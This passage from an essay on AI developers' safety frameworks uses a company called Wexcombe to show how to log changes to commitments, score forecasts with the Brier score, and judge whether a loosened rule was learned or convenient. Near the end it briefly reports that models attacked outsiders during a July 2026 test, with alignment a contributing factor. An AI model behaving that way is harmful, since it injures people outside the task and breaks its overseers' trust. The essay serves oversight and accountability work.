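Zhu proposes that companies list every material change to a commitment, with its direction. This would be more useful than requiring only a reason, since a company can give one general reason for dozens of changes. Marking the changes in the text helps too, but a reader of a long marked-up document still has to work out which edits matter.

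On 1 December, the outside reader should check both whether staff met the new limit and whether they found anything in the extra ten days that changed a safeguard. Meeting the limit would not by itself show that the change was worthwhile, since the new limit is easier to meet. If staff found nothing that changed a safeguard, customers had unassessed models for longer and Wexcombe gained little.

### Scoring the forecasts

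Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a way to score weather forecasts that also works for Wexcombe's expectations. The score is the average squared difference between each forecast's probability and its outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

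| Forecast for the year | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model will beat the expert average on the written test | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Novices will succeed at least twice as often with the model | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| Outside testers will find a reliable way past the filters | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| Someone will ask for an exception to a rule | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
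| Staff will finish every assessment within 20 working days | 0.8 | No | 0.64 |

The errors add up to 1.34, so the Brier score is 1.34 / 5 = 0.268. Wexcombe would have done slightly better by saying 50% every time.

A score of 0.268 does not show that the company's staff are bad at forecasting. If all five probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, the average score would be 0.172, but the company would still score 0.268 or worse about one time in five. A single outcome also makes a large difference. If staff had finished the late assessment on time, the score would have been 0.148.

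If Wexcombe scored 0.268 on 50 independent forecasts with the same mix of probabilities, bad luck would be a poor explanation, because a forecaster with well-judged probabilities would score that badly well under 1% of the time. At five forecasts a year, Wexcombe would need ten years to make 50. It could reach 50 much sooner by also forecasting routine events, such as each model's test scores and how long each assessment will take.

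More forecasts would not help much with catastrophes. In a year without one, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same score (0.0001 and 0.000001).

For now, the individual misses are more useful than the average. How the second forecast failed casts doubt on the written test, and the fifth failed because staff had not allowed time to repeat tests. Wexcombe can investigate both without deciding whether its staff are good forecasters.

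The company should not tie anyone's bonus to the score, because staff could improve it by forecasting near-certainties or by rushing an assessment they had predicted would finish on time.

### Telling a learned change from a convenient one

Wexcombe's longer assessment limit might reflect a lesson about how long good testing takes, or it might mainly suit the sales team. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that outsiders struggle to tell adaptation from weakening when companies publish neither a list of changes nor their reasons. Even when companies publish both, readers need a way to judge the reasons, and three questions can help.

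Sales staff asked for the longer limit on 11 August, before the company had recorded any evidence for it. The first assessment overran on 2 September. The overrun is still real evidence, but by then someone was already looking for a reason to extend the limit. By contrast, two biologists had questioned the written test in June, before anyone proposed a new rule for removing safeguards.

A company can get round this question by logging only the problems with rules it dislikes. The outside reader should therefore check emails and fault reports for events that staff never logged.

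**Could the same review have tightened the rule?** The longer limit does better on this question. The late assessment could justify either giving staff more time or keeping customers away until the assessment is finished, and Wexcombe seriously considered both. If nobody in a review can name a result that would have led to a stricter rule, the reviewers were only deciding how far to loosen it.

Zhu found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. A pattern like this could come from reviews that could only loosen rules, or from honest reviews of first versions that had promised too much. Zhu does not infer companies' motives.

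**Did the change come just before the rule would apply?** Wexcombe expects to assess Model 8 in April, a month after the revision. The longer limit would have helped the company almost immediately, so it is keeping the old limit for that model. Staff often examine a rule closely only when it is about to apply, so the timing does not prove a bad motive. But if the new rule is good, waiting for one model does little harm. A company should not delay a stricter rule, since the delay could expose people to the danger the company has just discovered.

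The timing and the order of events both count against the longer limit, and one overrun in four assessments is weak evidence for it. The head of biosecurity seems to have the better argument. Wexcombe can still adopt the longer limit, but it has told readers why they might distrust the change and has arranged to restore the old limit if the new one fails.

Stricter changes can be convenient too. Wexcombe's new condition for removing safeguards changes nothing for the company if it never planned to remove them. Readers should therefore look at what each change requires the company to do differently, not just count the rules that became stricter.

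### Practical objections

The records themselves take fairly little work, though companies may object that the whole process costs too much. If keeping the log takes two hours a week, the review takes eight people one day each, and the outside reader works for ten days, the total is about 30 working days a year.

Good evidence about biology costs far more. According to a METR post (2026), the real novice trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. The post's author thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap, and several developers could split the cost of one trial. A small company that can't afford even a share could still keep the records, but it should be cautious about loosening a threshold based on written tests alone.

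Lawyers may worry that the log will help someone sue the company. GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage early, candid reporting, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. These protections should cover the act of reporting and not the underlying conduct. Otherwise, a company could log a dangerous fault, leave it unfixed and escape responsibility. GovAI also wants developers to plan how they will fix failures and someone to check that they do, which would make this abuse harder.

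Keeping quiet is also becoming less practical. In October 2026, a White House task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A company will describe an incident more accurately at short notice if its staff have kept good notes.

A log about biological misuse could help an attacker, so Wexcombe leaves out dangerous details and gives the number of a record that it keeps in a more secure system. Few employees need to open that record, but the outside reader can, and she says publicly whether the missing details would change the company's conclusions. Wexcombe fixes the filter fault before publishing that uploaded files went unscanned. Trade secrets are easier to deal with, since readers can judge most threshold changes without knowing how the company trained its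 model.

The hardest objection is that models change faster than reviews finish. Developers launched four new frontier models while the real novice trial was running, and we can learn little from its mid-2025 results about what the much stronger models of late 2026 can do. But if a trial finds that a model helps novices, its stronger successors probably help them too, so the company can keep its safeguards on, whereas a finding of no help may be out of date as soon as a better model arrives. Wexcombe should therefore attach an expiry date to any finding it uses to relax a rule.

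A review can also proceed in stages. After models attacked outsiders during a test in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) first published a report on what had happened and its immediate response. On 23 October, it published its analysis of how the models' alignment had contributed. Wexcombe could likewise tighten a safeguard within days of a near miss and leave the threshold unchanged until it understands the cause.

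For evidence that takes longer to gather, METR's post suggests running trials about twice a year and using quicker tests on each model in between. This works only if the developer can strengthen safeguards after release. Wexcombe can, because its models run on its own servers. A company that publishes its model weights cannot take them back, so it needs the evidence before release, even if that means waiting for a trial to finish.
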